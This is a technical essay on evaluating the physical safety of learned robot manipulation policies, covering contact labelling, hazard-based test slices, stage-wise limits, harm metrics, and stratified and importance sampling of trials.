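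A cheaper option is to have a vision-language model label video of the rollouts. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested how well this works. Their benchmark, TouchSafeBench, has 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person share a home. The simulator records every contact, so the correct labels don't depend on anyone's judgement. In the first task, a model classifies the robot as safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person, based on three moments from an episode. In the second, it predicts whether contact is about to happen.

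The best of three models, GPT-5.5 with all camera views, labelled the current state correctly in 58.2 percent of clips, compared with 33 percent for guessing. One human expert got 75.3 percent right on a subset of the same clips. Averaged over models and types of input, the models recognised 39 percent of collisions with the person and 21 percent of collisions with the surroundings. When a wall filled the arm camera's view, their explanations sometimes attributed this to closeness rather than a collision.

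The three models also raised many false alarms. When a person was within 1.5 metres but no contact followed, GPT-5.5 with all views predicted contact in 74 percent of clips, compared with 22 percent for the expert. An overhead map of the scene cut its false alarms to 34 percent but made it worse at recognising contact that was already happening. All three models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

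The problem also occurs with real images, not just simulated ones. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 recordings of a mobile robot among walking people and compared its distance estimates with motion capture. The correlation was 0.24 in one task and 0.44 in the other. Its accuracy in judging whether the robot was currently within a metre of someone was about chance. These figures are rough because each task had only 50 clips, but a tool this inaccurate can't sort rollouts into bands 20 or 40 centimetres wide.

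Poor labels also hide regressions, because they put rollouts with no person nearby into the high-risk slice. In the invented update, 40 of 1,000 rollouts had a person nearby. Suppose a labeller finds 32 of those 40 and wrongly adds 96 of the other 960. The true rate of harmful events near people rose fourfold, from 0.5 to 2 percent, but the rate in the labelled slice would only roughly double, from about 0.28 to 0.58 percent.

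Human labellers have limits too. The expert in TouchSafeBench also found contact with the surroundings hardest to see, because light contact may leave no visible trace and no camera showed the robot's whole body. Instruments are a better way to measure distance and contact. A language model may still help find clips that someone should check.

### Force sensors in place of people

Tests of how hard an untested policy hits should use a measuring device instead of a person. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that standard methods already exist for measuring contact force and pressure. Judging from the collision model, the device needs a force sensor behind a spring as stiff as the body part, with a pressure-sensitive surface to record the contact area. It can be bolted to a wall to represent a trapped hand, or mounted on a sliding carriage with the right mass to represent a hand that can move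 away.

For a learned policy, the device also has to look like part of a person. A VLA chooses its movements from camera images, so it may slow down for something that looks like a hand but not for a metal post, or the other way round. A conventional robot that follows a fixed path will hit a bare sensor on a post just as it would hit a hand. The tester should put the sensor inside a realistic hand and arm, and check on video, with real people at a safe distance, that the policy responds to the dummy as it does to a person.

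The policy also keeps acting after contact. It may pull back or push harder because the mug is not yet on the shelf. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore argue that predicting the load from a particular robot requires a model that includes its controller. A test should let the policy keep running after first contact, with an independent force cut-off to protect the equipment, and record both the first peak and the sustained force. A dummy can be programmed to move into the robot's path, but it won't flinch or try to pull its wrist free as a person might.

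## How should tests be divided by tool and by stage of the task?

A force sensor in a dummy hand can show whether a push from a bare gripper would hurt someone. The sensor is much less useful when the gripper holds a knife, because a blade can cut skin at a small fraction of the 140-newton limit. To judge the risk, a tester therefore needs to know what the robot is holding and what it is doing with it, as well as distance and speed.

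### What a held tool changes

Ten newtons spread over a square centimetre of padding is a gentle push, but the same force produces 100 times the pressure when a blade with an edge 0.1 millimetres wide touches the skin along one centimetre. Sharp objects therefore need criteria beyond the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, and a sensible limit for a blade is no contact.

A hot tool can burn someone without moving, so a low speed doesn't make it safe. It also stays dangerous after the robot has put it down.

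A heavy tool is most dangerous when the robot drops it. A pan that falls 90 centimetres lands at about 4.2 m/s, more than four times the highest robot speed in the previous section.

A long tool extends the robot's reach, and its tip can move much faster than the gripper. Suppose a knife's tip is 25 centimetres from the wrist's axis and the wrist turns at 2 radians per second, about a third of a full turn each second. The rotation alone moves the tip at 0.5 m/s. If the gripper is also moving at 0.25 m/s, the tip may reach 0.75 m/s. A tester who measured only the gripper would put this moment in the slowest speed band instead of the fastest.

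Finally, a container can spill. Boiling water from a tilted kettle can reach someone whom the arm itself can't touch.

### Slices by hazard instead of by name

These hazards make better slices than tool names do. A "knife" slice would include a blunt butter knife but leave out scissors, a vegetable peeler and a broken glass.

| Slice | Examples | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed edge or point | Kitchen knife, scissors, skewer | Any contact with a person, distance from the blade to the person |
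| Hot surface | Pan from the stove, iron | Temperature, any contact, where the robot leaves the tool |
| Heavy | Cast-iron pan, full pot | Slips, drops and their height |
| Long | Ladle, broom, bread knife | Position and speed of the tip |
| Harmful contents | Boiling water, bleach | Tilt, spills |
| None of these | Sponge, short wooden spoon | Contact force, as for a bare gripper |

Grouping tools by hazard also gives each slice more data. Suppose a policy has a harmful event in 3 percent of rollouts with each sharp tool, and the tester runs 5 rollouts with each of 20 such tools. The tester has an 86 percent chance of seeing no harmful event with a given tool, but only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in all 100 rollouts. The tester should still record each tool's name, in case one tool accounts for most of the harm.

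A pan of hot oil belongs in several of these slices. The tester can still judge each slice separately, but the slices' shares add up to more than 100 percent, so the tester can't use them in the weighted-sum formula for the average. A tool's hazards can also change during a rollout, since a pan that is cold when the robot picks it up may be hot by the time the robot puts it down.

*SafeManip* contains a catalogue that could support dividing tests this way. It covers 262 kinds of object and fixture and 60 properties, including hazards such as contamination. The developers took some properties from the simulator's data and derived others from simple rules, such as that uncooked meat is raw. They added the rest with help from a language model and checked them. A safety rule written for a property applies to every object that has it, including objects added later.

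### Failing with a tool and causing harm with it

Robots seem to be worse at using tools than at moving objects directly. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested seven general-purpose policies on real Franka arms at seven universities. The evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes. In each comparison, they ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which was which. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why. They then scored the other five policies on the same task, so the 612 comparisons produced 4,284 rollouts.

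Atreya and colleagues report that the policies were more reliable at picking up, placing, pushing and simple opening or closing than at wiping, scooping and other tool use. With tools, the policies often made only part of the movement or froze. The paper gives no success rate for tool use. Because the evaluators chose the tasks, the tool tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

π0-FAST-DROID was the strongest policy overall. But according to a summary that a language model wrote from the evaluators' comments, it lost or tied most comparisons that involved using tools to erase, wipe or stir. The recorded win rates supported most of the summary's claims about how the policies compared. A laboratory that used the overall ranking to choose a policy for wiping tables might therefore choose a weaker one.

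These scores measure task failure rather than harm. A robot that slices a pear and then swings the blade into someone's arm still counts as a success, while one that freezes safely with its knife flat on the board counts as a failure.

*HazardArena* (2026) separates skill from judgement by testing policies in matched pairs of situations, one safe and one unsafe. For the fruit task, the safe situation might be a pear on a board, and the unsafe one the same pear with somebody's hand resting on it. If a policy can't cut the pear in either situation, its failure to cut in the unsafe one isn't evidence of good judgement. The benchmark also scores how far a policy gets towards the dangerous outcome, so a dangerous attempt counts even if the robot doesn't complete it.

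Further training on safe examples alone made several VLAs better at the safe tasks but also more likely to carry out the matched dangerous ones. *HazardArena* tested two remedies. In one, a vision-language model checked for danger while the robot was running, but it failed to recognise some hazards. In the other, the policies were also trained on examples of refusing, but they learned to react to surface patterns instead of the danger. The benchmark's tests on a physical Franka arm showed the same trends.

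This is more direct evidence than the update studies discussed earlier that training can raise ordinary success and dangerous behaviour together. But the danger in these pairs comes from what the robot does in a given scene, so the result doesn't show how often a retrained robot would injure someone nearby.

### Six stages of cutting fruit beside a person

Suppose a robot has to cut a melon on a counter while a person works next to it. A tester can divide the task into six stages, each with its own hazards. The limits in this table are illustrative.

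| Stage | Begins when | Main hazard | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | The arm starts towards the knife | The arm hits the person or knocks the knife off the counter | Distance and speed limits for a bare gripper |
| Grasp | A finger touches the knife | The gripper closes on the blade, or the handle twists | Fingers touch only the handle; the knife turns less than 10° in the grip |
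| Transport | The knife leaves the counter | The blade sweeps past the person | No contact; distance and speed limits apply to the tip |
| Use | The blade touches the melon | The blade slips towards a hand | The blade stays over the board; the robot stops if a hand comes within 35 cm |
| Release | The gripper starts to open | The knife falls or ends up over the counter's edge | The knife lies flat before the gripper opens |
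| Retreat | The gripper no longer touches the knife | The arm drags the knife or hits the person | The knife stays still; bare-gripper limits apply |

A single limit for the whole task would work poorly, because the robot has to press hard on the blade to cut the melon, but the same force during transport would mean the knife had hit something. Opening the gripper is harmless during approach, necessary during release and dangerous during transport.

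The tester should define the stages by events that sensors can detect, such as contact with the handle, so that two people would divide a recording the same way. A robot may also repeat a stage. If it drops the knife and picks it up again, the second grasp is another chance to cause harm.

### Rules about the order of events

Many of these limits concern order, for example that the knife must lie flat before the gripper opens. *SafeManip* writes such rules in linear temporal logic for finite recordings, which works with facts that are true or false at each moment. The rule for a stable grasp is

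$$\mathbf{G}\bigl(\text{grasped} \Rightarrow (\text{stable}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{released})\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ and the arrow work as in the tilt rule above and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". Once the robot has grasped an object, its grip must stay stable until it lets go. The rule for release is

$$\mathbf{G}\bigl(\text{released} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\ \text{settled}\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some later moment". In practice, the object has five seconds to come to rest on a suitable surface.

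The benchmark's rules fall into eight categories: grasp, release, collisions, contamination from raw food, starting an action in unsafe conditions, doors and drawers that hit something, spills and missed containers, and reaching into enclosed spaces.

The ten short formulas became 20 working checks. The literal grasp rule fails a robot that is still holding the object correctly when the recording ends, because the release never happens. The working version allows this. The literal rule could also treat a fall from the gripper as a release, so a separate check tests whether the gripper was opening or the object already had support.

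Each check has a trigger, such as the start of a grasp. If the check for rule $\varphi$ is triggered $N_\varphi$ times and the robot breaks the rule $V_\varphi$ times, the rule's score is $V_\varphi/N_\varphi$. After a violation, the program resumes checking once the robot has recovered, so it can count repeated violations in one rollout. It also records how long each violation lasts.

The checks rarely raise false alarms. They flagged 0.73 percent of cases in human demonstrations of the RoboCasa365 tasks, compared with 6.6 percent for the robot policies. A human review of all 81 flagged cases from the RoboCasa365 and LIBERO demonstrations confirmed every one. The review covered only 19 unflagged cases, so it provides less evidence about missed violations.

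The collision check would miss too much in tests with knives, because it counts a forbidden contact only if it lasts more than 20 time steps, or one second, regardless of force. That tolerance may suit a forearm brushing a cupboard, but a blade can cut someone in far less time, so the tests for each tool need their own tolerance.

### Harm per rollout, per stage reached or per second

A tester comparing two policies has to choose what to divide the number of harmful events by, and this choice can reverse which policy looks safer. In this invented example, a developer compares two fruit-cutting policies, and each rollout contains at most one harmful event, always during cutting.

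| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rollouts that reach the cutting stage | 200 | 800 |
| Total cutting time | 4,000 s | 8,000 s |
| Harmful events | 10 | 24 |
| **Per 100 rollouts** | **1.0** | **2.4** |
| **Per 100 times the stage was reached** | **5.0** | **3.0** |
| **Per 1,000 seconds of cutting** | **2.5** | **3.0** |

The new policy is safer each time it starts cutting, but it starts cutting four times as often. Harm per rollout, like the violation rate on ManiGuard, is a product of two factors. It is the chance of reaching the cutting stage multiplied by the chance of harm once there. The chance of reaching the stage rose from 0.2 to 0.8 and the chance of harm once there fell from 0.05 to 0.03, so harm per rollout rose from 1 percent to 2.4 percent. The chance of harm at that stage would have had to fall to 0.0125 to keep harm per rollout at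 1 percent.

Which rate matters depends on what people do when the robot fails. If a cook lets the robot try once per melon and takes over when it fails, harm per rollout is the right measure, and the new policy injures people more often. But if the robot keeps trying until the melon is cut, the new policy is safer because it needs fewer attempts. Assuming that every rollout that reaches the cutting stage also finishes the job, the old policy needs 500 rollouts to cut 100 melons and causes 5 harmful events on average, while the new policy needs 125 rollouts and causes 3.

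Harm per second is useful when the danger lasts as long as the exposure, as with a hot pan. In this example, the rate rises because the new policy cuts twice as fast, taking 10 seconds instead of 20. A robot can also lower the rate by delaying, since holding a knife still for a minute adds 60 fairly safe seconds to the total.

Of the three measures, harm per stage reached best shows whether a policy has become more careful, but it can mislead because a poor policy may reach the cutting stage only in easy scenes. Suppose an old and a new policy both cause harm in 2 percent of easy cuts and 6 percent of hard ones. If the old policy reaches the cutting stage only in easy scenes and the new one reaches it equally often in easy and hard scenes, their harm rates are 2 and 4 percent, although they cut equally carefully.

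The tester can avoid this by starting both policies from the same positions with the knife already in the gripper. These positions may not resemble the ones a policy would reach by itself, so the tester still needs complete rollouts to estimate how much harm the robot would cause in use.

### Are more capable policies less safe per opportunity?

*SafeManip* tested five policies on 50 RoboCasa365 tasks and seven on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 rollouts of each task. It offers only weak evidence for its conclusion that the most capable policies are often the least safe per opportunity. On RoboCasa365, policies with higher success rates tended to have more violations per triggered event (r = 0.66), but with only five policies, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 23 percent of the time. On LIBERO, the more successful policies were clearly safer (r = −0.99).

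The choice of denominator also mattered less than in the fruit example. The policies ranked in the same order whether they were compared by violations per triggered event or by the share of rollouts with a violation.

Weaker policies triggered more events per rollout than stronger ones, because they retried grasps and bumped into things, but stronger policies triggered a wider range of rules. Improving a policy can therefore lower harm per rollout by reducing retries, or raise it by taking the robot to later, more dangerous stages.

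Comparing three training methods for the same VLA, GR00T N1.5, is more informative than the correlations. Success rose from 17.8 percent with the weakest method to 54.7 percent with the strongest, while violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. Triggered events and violations both fell by 26 percent. Violations fell because there were fewer triggered events, and the robot handled the average event no better.

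The average stayed stable even though two of its components moved in opposite directions. Violations of the grasp rules fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per triggered event, while violations of the containment rules, which cover spills and objects that miss their container, rose from 0.038 to 0.082. These changes had little effect on the average because collisions and unsafe starts made up 88 percent of triggered events, and their violation rates barely changed. The containment figures are imprecise because those rules were triggered less often. Still, a developer who wanted the robot to carry boiling water should investigate the increase in containment violations before using the more successful version.

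Two further results support judging stages and kinds of task separately. On RoboCasa365, violations per triggered event rose from about 0.03 in single-skill tasks to 0.075 in the longest tasks. In plating and serving tasks, successful rollouts had more violations per triggered event than all rollouts did (about 0.10 compared with 0.06), which suggests that the robots often finished these tasks through unsafe contact.

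Safety instructions didn't solve the problem. In an exploratory test with the best-trained GR00T N1.5, a long list of them only reduced the share of rollouts with a violation from 71.8 to 65.1 percent, while success fell from 43.9 to 6.9 percent. The number of unsafe rollouts per success therefore rose from 1.6 to 9.4. The baseline differs from the one in the training comparison, so these figures should only be compared with each other.

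### New failures at later stages

An improved policy may enter stages that the old one rarely reached. Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observed this in simulation in *RoboCoEvo*. Their system uses a language-model agent to sort a policy's failures by the step where the robot got stuck and the pattern that led to it. For each group, the agent writes one program that detects the failure and another that recovers from it. The successful recoveries become training data for the next version of the policy.

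One test task was canning meat. After two rounds of training, the robot met an average of 9 percent of the task's goals, up from 2 percent, but it never completed the whole task. It had become better at taking the jar out of the cabinet, so more rollouts reached the steps of opening the jar and fetching the sausage, where the robot failed in ways that hadn't appeared before.

The results for all six household tasks in this benchmark resemble the fruit example. Between the first and second rounds of training, the share of rollouts with one of the targeted failures rose from 69 to 82 percent. But when one occurred, the chance that the robot never recovered and the rollout failed dropped from 78 to 65 percent. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the share of all rollouts ruined by these failures fell only from 54.2 to 53.8 percent. The comparison is approximate because the agent revised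 the list of failures and its detection programs between the rounds.

That revision was necessary because the first set of programs correctly identified 97 percent of the original policy's failed rollouts on these tasks, but only 54 percent of the retrained policy's. Qi and colleagues studied task failures rather than harm, but a list of harmful events could go out of date in the same way. If the old fruit-cutting policy never got as far as putting the knife down, a tester working from its rollouts would have no reason to check whether the knife was left sticking out over the edge of the counter.

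### Changing the instruction partway through

People may also change their minds while a robot is working. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tests how 13 VLA configurations respond in simulation. It has 40 changes of instruction, which arrive as the robot approaches an object, grasps or lifts it, or carries it to its destination.

On the original object-moving tasks, the policies succeeded in 95.8 percent of rollouts on average. When the instruction switched to a different object partway through, they succeeded in 1.6 percent. When the instruction gave a new destination for the same object, success rates ranged from 36.4 to 68.8 percent.

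The effect of the stage depended on whether the destination or the object changed. One policy, DM0.5, followed 64.4 percent of early changes of destination, 58.8 percent of middle ones and 48.8 percent of late ones. Most policies followed almost no changes of object at any stage. In a smaller test with π0 and π0.5, both policies handled all 10 changes of destination. Neither handled any of 5 changes of object once it had firmly gripped the original object, although both could do the new task from the beginning.

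When a policy did switch objects successfully, it usually finished the old task first, as DM0.5 did in 184 of 192 cases. If a robot did this with a knife, someone who told it to put the knife down and fetch a spoon might have to wait until it finished cutting, so a robot that takes spoken corrections still needs a stop button.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple remedy without retraining. When the instruction changed, a short script opened the gripper if it was closed, moved the arm back to its starting posture and then let the policy continue. These are the results for changes of object that arrived after the robot had a firm grip:

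| | π0.5 | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New task completed, no script | 1 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| New task completed, arm moved back only | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| New task completed, gripper opened and arm moved back | 19 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Object dropped without support, gripper opened and arm moved back | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Opening the gripper greatly increased success, but the robot dropped the object almost every time. When the instruction changed before the robot had grasped anything, moving the arm back was enough to raise success from 0 to 20 of 50 for π0.5 and from 4 to 25 of 50 for DM0.5. The script is therefore a reasonable fix during approach, and perhaps also when the robot is holding a sponge, but if the robot is holding a knife, the script would drop it next to the person who gave the new instruction.

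## How should limited trials be spent, and how are unlisted risky slices found?

Dividing a test by distance, speed, tool and stage produces dozens of slices, more than a laboratory can cover with 20 trials per task. Even 1,000 trials would include only about 40 with a person nearby if situations came up as often as in the invented update. The tester can learn more from the same number of trials by testing risky situations more often and correcting for the extra risky trials afterwards.

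### Dividing 1,000 trials between two slices

Take the new policy from the invented update. A person is nearby in 4 percent of real use, and 2 percent of those rollouts contain a harmful event. The rate elsewhere is 0.1 percent. If the tester measures a harm rate $\hat h_k$ from $n_k$ rollouts in slice $k$, the stratified estimate of weighted harm is

$$\hat H = \sum_k p_k\, s_k\, \hat h_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the slice's share of real use and $s_k$ its severity weight. The number of trials doesn't appear in this formula, so the tester can choose it freely without biasing the estimate. It affects only the precision. For independent rollouts, the variance is

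$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat H) = \sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{n_k}, \qquad a_k = p_k\, s_k \sqrt{h_k(1-h_k)} .$$

One more trial in slice $k$ lowers the variance by $a_k^2/[n_k(n_k+1)]$, or roughly $(a_k/n_k)^2$. If $a_k/n_k$ is higher in one slice than in another, moving a trial to the first slice improves the estimate. At the best allocation this ratio is therefore the same everywhere, which gives

$$n_k = N\,\frac{a_k}{\sum_j a_j} .$$

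This is Neyman allocation. With equal severity weights, $a_k$ is 0.04 × 0.14 = 0.0056 near people and 0.96 × 0.0316 = 0.0303 elsewhere, so the near-person slice gets about 16 percent of the trials. Giving that slice a severity weight of 20 raises its $a_k$ to 0.112 and its share to 79 percent.

| | Proportional | Neyman, equal weights | Neyman, weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a person near | 40 | 156 | 787 |
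| Trials with nobody near | 960 | 844 | 213 |
| Harmful events expected near people | 0.8 | 3.1 | 15.7 |
| Standard error, harm rate near people | 2.2 points | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Standard error, overall harm rate | 0.13 points | 0.11 points | 0.21 points |
| Standard error, weighted harm per 100 rollouts | 1.77 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The true weighted harm is about 1.7 per 100 rollouts, and the proportional test's standard error is just as large. That test would need about 15,500 trials to match the precision that the allocation in the last column achieves with 1,000. But that allocation also gives the least precise estimate of the overall harm rate, because its 213 trials with nobody near will probably contain no harmful events. The tester therefore has to decide whether the test is meant to estimate weighted harm or the overall harm rate.

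### What the tester must guess first

The formula depends on the harm rates that the test is supposed to measure. The old policy's rates are a natural first guess. With a weight of 20, using them allocates 568 trials near people instead of 787, because they don't include the regression. This raises the standard error of the weighted harm only from 0.45 to 0.49.

A small pilot test can distort the allocation much more. If the tester starts with 20 rollouts near people, there is a 67 percent chance that none contains a harmful event. In that case the estimated variance is zero, and the formula assigns no further trials to the most dangerous slice.

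Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, measured this problem on statistical benchmarks without robots. In one benchmark, with five groups whose error rates ranged from 2 to 35 percent, a method that always allocated samples according to its latest variance estimates had 5 to 79 times the squared error of the ideal allocation, depending on the number of samples. Giving every group the same number of samples resulted in only 1.4 to 1.5 times the ideal allocation's squared error.

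Their own method represents each group's unknown variance with a probability distribution. Before each sample, it draws one variance per group from these distributions and picks the group where another sample would help most if the draws were correct. Draws for a group with few samples vary widely, so the method still picks that group sometimes. This kept the squared error within about 15 percent of the ideal.

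Morikawa and colleagues also warn that optimising a single average can leave too few samples for small groups that matter for safety, and they recommend minimum quotas. For a robot, that means fixing a minimum number of trials for every critical slice, whatever the formula gives. The formula can also account for the time or money each trial takes. If a trial in slice $k$ takes an amount $c_k$, the best allocation is proportional to $a_k/\sqrt{c_k}$, so a slice whose trials take four times as long because they use a dummy hand should have its weight halved.

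### Reweighting before quoting an average

A test with 787 trials near people has a different mix of situations from real use. Pooling all its results would give a harm rate of 1.6 percent, nine times the true 0.176 percent, and a success rate of 83.0 percent instead of 93.4 percent. Averages from tests with different mixes can't be compared, so the tester has to weight each slice's rate by its share of real use before reporting an average.

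Those shares are often uncertain. If a person is nearby in 8 percent of real use instead of 4, the overall harm rate is 0.252 percent. The rates within the two slices stay the same, so if a report includes them, readers can calculate separate averages for a canteen and a one-person flat.

### Importance sampling, step by step

Within the slice "person nearby", some combinations of distance, direction and arm speed are much riskier than others, and there may be too many to give each its own quota. Importance sampling handles this by giving every situation its own correction:

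1. The tester describes how often each situation $s$ occurs in real use, as a distribution $P(s)$.
2. The tester chooses another distribution, the proposal $q(s)$, which picks risky situations more often.
3. The robot runs in $N$ situations drawn from $q$, and the tester records whether each rollout contains a harmful event ($f_i = 1$) or not ($f_i = 0$).
4. Each result gets the weight $w(s) = P(s)/q(s)$, and the estimate is

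$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(s_i)\, f_i .$$

Weighting each trial by $P(s)/q(s)$ means that, on average, situation $s$ contributes $q(s)\times P(s)/q(s) = P(s)$ times its harm rate, as it would in real use. Suppose half the trials in the invented example have a person nearby. Those trials get a weight of 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, and the others get 0.96/0.5 = 1.92. In 1,000 trials the tester expects 10 harmful events near people and 0.5 elsewhere, so the expected estimate of the harm rate is (10 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 1.92)/1,000, or 0.176 percent.

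A proposal that rarely samples a dangerous situation can make the result look much more certain than it is. Suppose someone reaches in from behind the robot in 1 percent of real use, and the robot hits them in a tenth of those cases. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the true harm rate. If the proposal samples the situation only once in 10,000 draws, about 99 percent of 1,000-trial tests will contain no such collision. Both the estimate and its error bar then leave out this harm, because the tester calculates them from the same results. In the remaining tests, a single collision has a weight of 100 and adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. These rare overestimates balance the many tests that miss the harm, so the estimate is correct only on average over many tests.

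Mixing the normal distribution into the proposal limits the damage. If the tester draws a share $\alpha$ of the situations from $q$ and the rest from $P$, the weight becomes

$$w(s) = \frac{P(s)}{\alpha\, q(s) + (1-\alpha)\,P(s)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, no weight can exceed 2. The same test now includes about five rollouts in which someone reaches in from behind, and one collision adds only 0.2 points. The mixture makes the estimate more stable, but the test can still miss a hazard, since there is a 60 percent chance that none of these rollouts ends in a collision.

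### How much does targeting help?

Targeting reduces the number of trials needed most when failures cluster in a few recognisable situations. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to measure how often language models fail at easy mathematics problems whose names and numbers vary. In the best case, one value of one number accounted for 81 percent of a model's failures, and the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. On another problem type, where the same model's failures were more spread out, the method needed almost as many runs as uniform sampling.

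The saving also depended on how predictable the failures were. The 156-fold gain came from taking the majority answer of 16 attempts at each problem, which removes most one-off mistakes. With 4 attempts, the gain on the same problem type was 1.06-fold. A robot normally gets one attempt per situation, and its failures can depend on small variations in grip or friction, so the smaller gain may be the better guide for robots.

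Kim and colleagues could also check their error bars, because they had enough stored answers to calculate the failure rate almost exactly. They repeated each estimate 100 times and kept only the settings in which about 99 percent of the error bars contained the true rate. Nobody can do this for a physical robot whose true harm rate is unknown.

Importance sampling can still help when the proposal is slightly wrong. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which starting conditions would make a simulated drone leave its permitted height range. The predicted region missed some of the failures, so they took only 15 percent of the test conditions from it and the rest from the normal distribution. After a million simulated flights, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38 percent on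 the failure rate, compared with 1.43 percent from ordinary sampling. The true rate was about 1.37 percent. In a simpler test with one car braking behind another, the predicted region was more accurate and the bound approached the true rate much faster.

### A walking robot that fails once in 2,800 runs

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the method, entirely in simulation, to a learned policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot crosses terrain whose bumps and hollows vary in position, width and height, giving 10,000 possible combinations. It fails if it falls, gets stuck, runs out of time, or hits something with its body or thigh with a force of more than 80 newtons.

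The original policy failed in about 3.58 of every 10,000 rollouts, or one in 2,800. At that rate, seeing 100 failures on random terrain would take about 280,000 rollouts. He et al. instead trained a small neural network to score how risky each piece of terrain was for the robot in its current position. When at least one score was high enough, they drew the next piece mainly according to the scores, with 1 percent uniform sampling mixed in. They ran about 120,000 rollouts per policy this way and used importance weights to correct the results for the non-uniform sampling.

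After six rounds of retraining and an adjustment to the rule that switches between the old and retrained policies, the estimated failure rate was 1.47 in 10,000. This average doesn't show that the new system failed in 335 matched rollouts where the old one had succeeded, and succeeded in 681 where the old one had failed. Random terrain would have produced only about 43 failures by the old policy in a test of this size, too few to study such changes in detail. The 335 new failures don't give a rate for ordinary use, because the test favoured dangerous terrain, and some may be due to chance. Sorting them by bump height and position would show whether any kind of terrain had become more dangerous.

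The estimated rates apply only to a mix in which all 10,000 terrain combinations are equally common, which is not the case on any real street or staircase. The weights also multiply from step to step, so although a 1 percent uniform mixture caps the weight of one step at 100, two steps together could reach 10,000. He and colleagues therefore switch to uniform sampling in some circumstances to keep the total weight from becoming too extreme.

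The same risk model selected the training terrain, switched between the policies and guided the test. If it missed a type of dangerous terrain, the robot would get little practice there and the test would seldom visit it. Using a separate risk model for the final test would make the test less likely to miss the same terrain.

The study also included a physical arm that put a banana on a plate. Its 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of 12.44. This measure is

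$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of trials if all weights are the same and falls when a few trials dominate. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 11.15 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 6.2 to 16.7. That interval is narrower than the one from 50 ordinary trials, which would run from about 5 to 23 percent. The two figures don't contradict each other. Most of the failures happened in situations with small weights, so the estimate varied little from one resampling of the data to the next. But a failure in an apparently easy scene could change it sharply. If the test used the same 10 percent uniform mixture as the data collection, one such failure could have added up to 20 percentage points.

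He and colleagues adapted their approach from self-driving cars, where serious crashes are so rare that ordinary test drives include almost none. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the traffic around a tested car to create dangerous situations more often. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. In a 2026 paper, Feng's group used the idea for training, concentrating on avoidable crashes and near misses and letting a specialist driving policy take over when the estimated risk was high.

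There is no household-robot equivalent of the large traffic datasets that show how often cars brake or change lanes. Without a good estimate of how often people reach past a robot arm, the tester can't calculate reliable weights, no matter how many trials the robot completes.

### Choosing real trials one at a time

A tester with a budget of 100 real trials can also use the results so far to choose the next trial. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this with the VLA π0 on a real arm in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. The three tasks were picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside. The researchers varied the object's position, the table height and the camera position.

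They first ran the policy once in every usable combination, which took 2,331 trials of about a minute each. They then replayed the selection process offline, revealing a recorded result only when the method chose that trial. The method started with 30 random trials. After each result, it updated a statistical model that predicted the policy's score in all the untested combinations, and chose the next trial to reduce the model's uncertainty.

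Most versions of the method needed 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 than random testing to predict the remaining scores equally accurately. Part of this reduction may come from the prediction model rather than the choice of trials, because random testing always used one type of model and the best active version used another. The experiment also assumed that the policy always gets the same score in the same situation.

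The resulting map of scores can reveal weak conditions. For example, π0 did much worse on the lowest table than on the highest, although its training data included equal numbers of demonstrations at both heights. But the scores measured progress through the task, such as touching or lifting the block, which tends to change gradually as an object moves across the table. This helps the model predict scores for untested conditions. If a harmful event happens in 1 trial out of 200, 100 trials give the model almost no data on it. A continuous measure, such as peak force or the smallest distance to a dummy hand, would probably work better.

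The average of the selected trials is not an estimate of performance in use. Liao and colleagues always ran the combination with the highest information score, so there are no selection probabilities for calculating importance weights. To estimate average performance in use, the tester has to use the model's predictions for every combination or run a separate random sample of trials.

### Adding simulated trials to real ones

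Simulated rollouts are easy to run, but pooling thousands of them with a few real ones doesn't work because the real results barely affect the pooled rate. If 10,000 simulated rollouts have a harm rate of 1 percent and 100 real ones have a rate of 4 percent, the pooled rate is 1.03 percent.

A better method uses the simulator only to correct for an unusually easy or hard selection of real trials. The tester runs $n$ real trials, simulates the same $n$ starting conditions, and simulates a much larger number $M$ of conditions from the same mix. If $\bar y$ is the average real result and $\bar g$ the average simulated one, the estimate is

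$$\hat\mu = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar g_M - \bar g_n) .$$

If the real trials happened to have easy starting conditions, the simulator should show less harm in those $n$ conditions than in the $M$ others, which raises the estimate. If the simulator overstates harm by the same amount everywhere, both simulated averages rise equally and the error cancels. For any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, the estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is poor.

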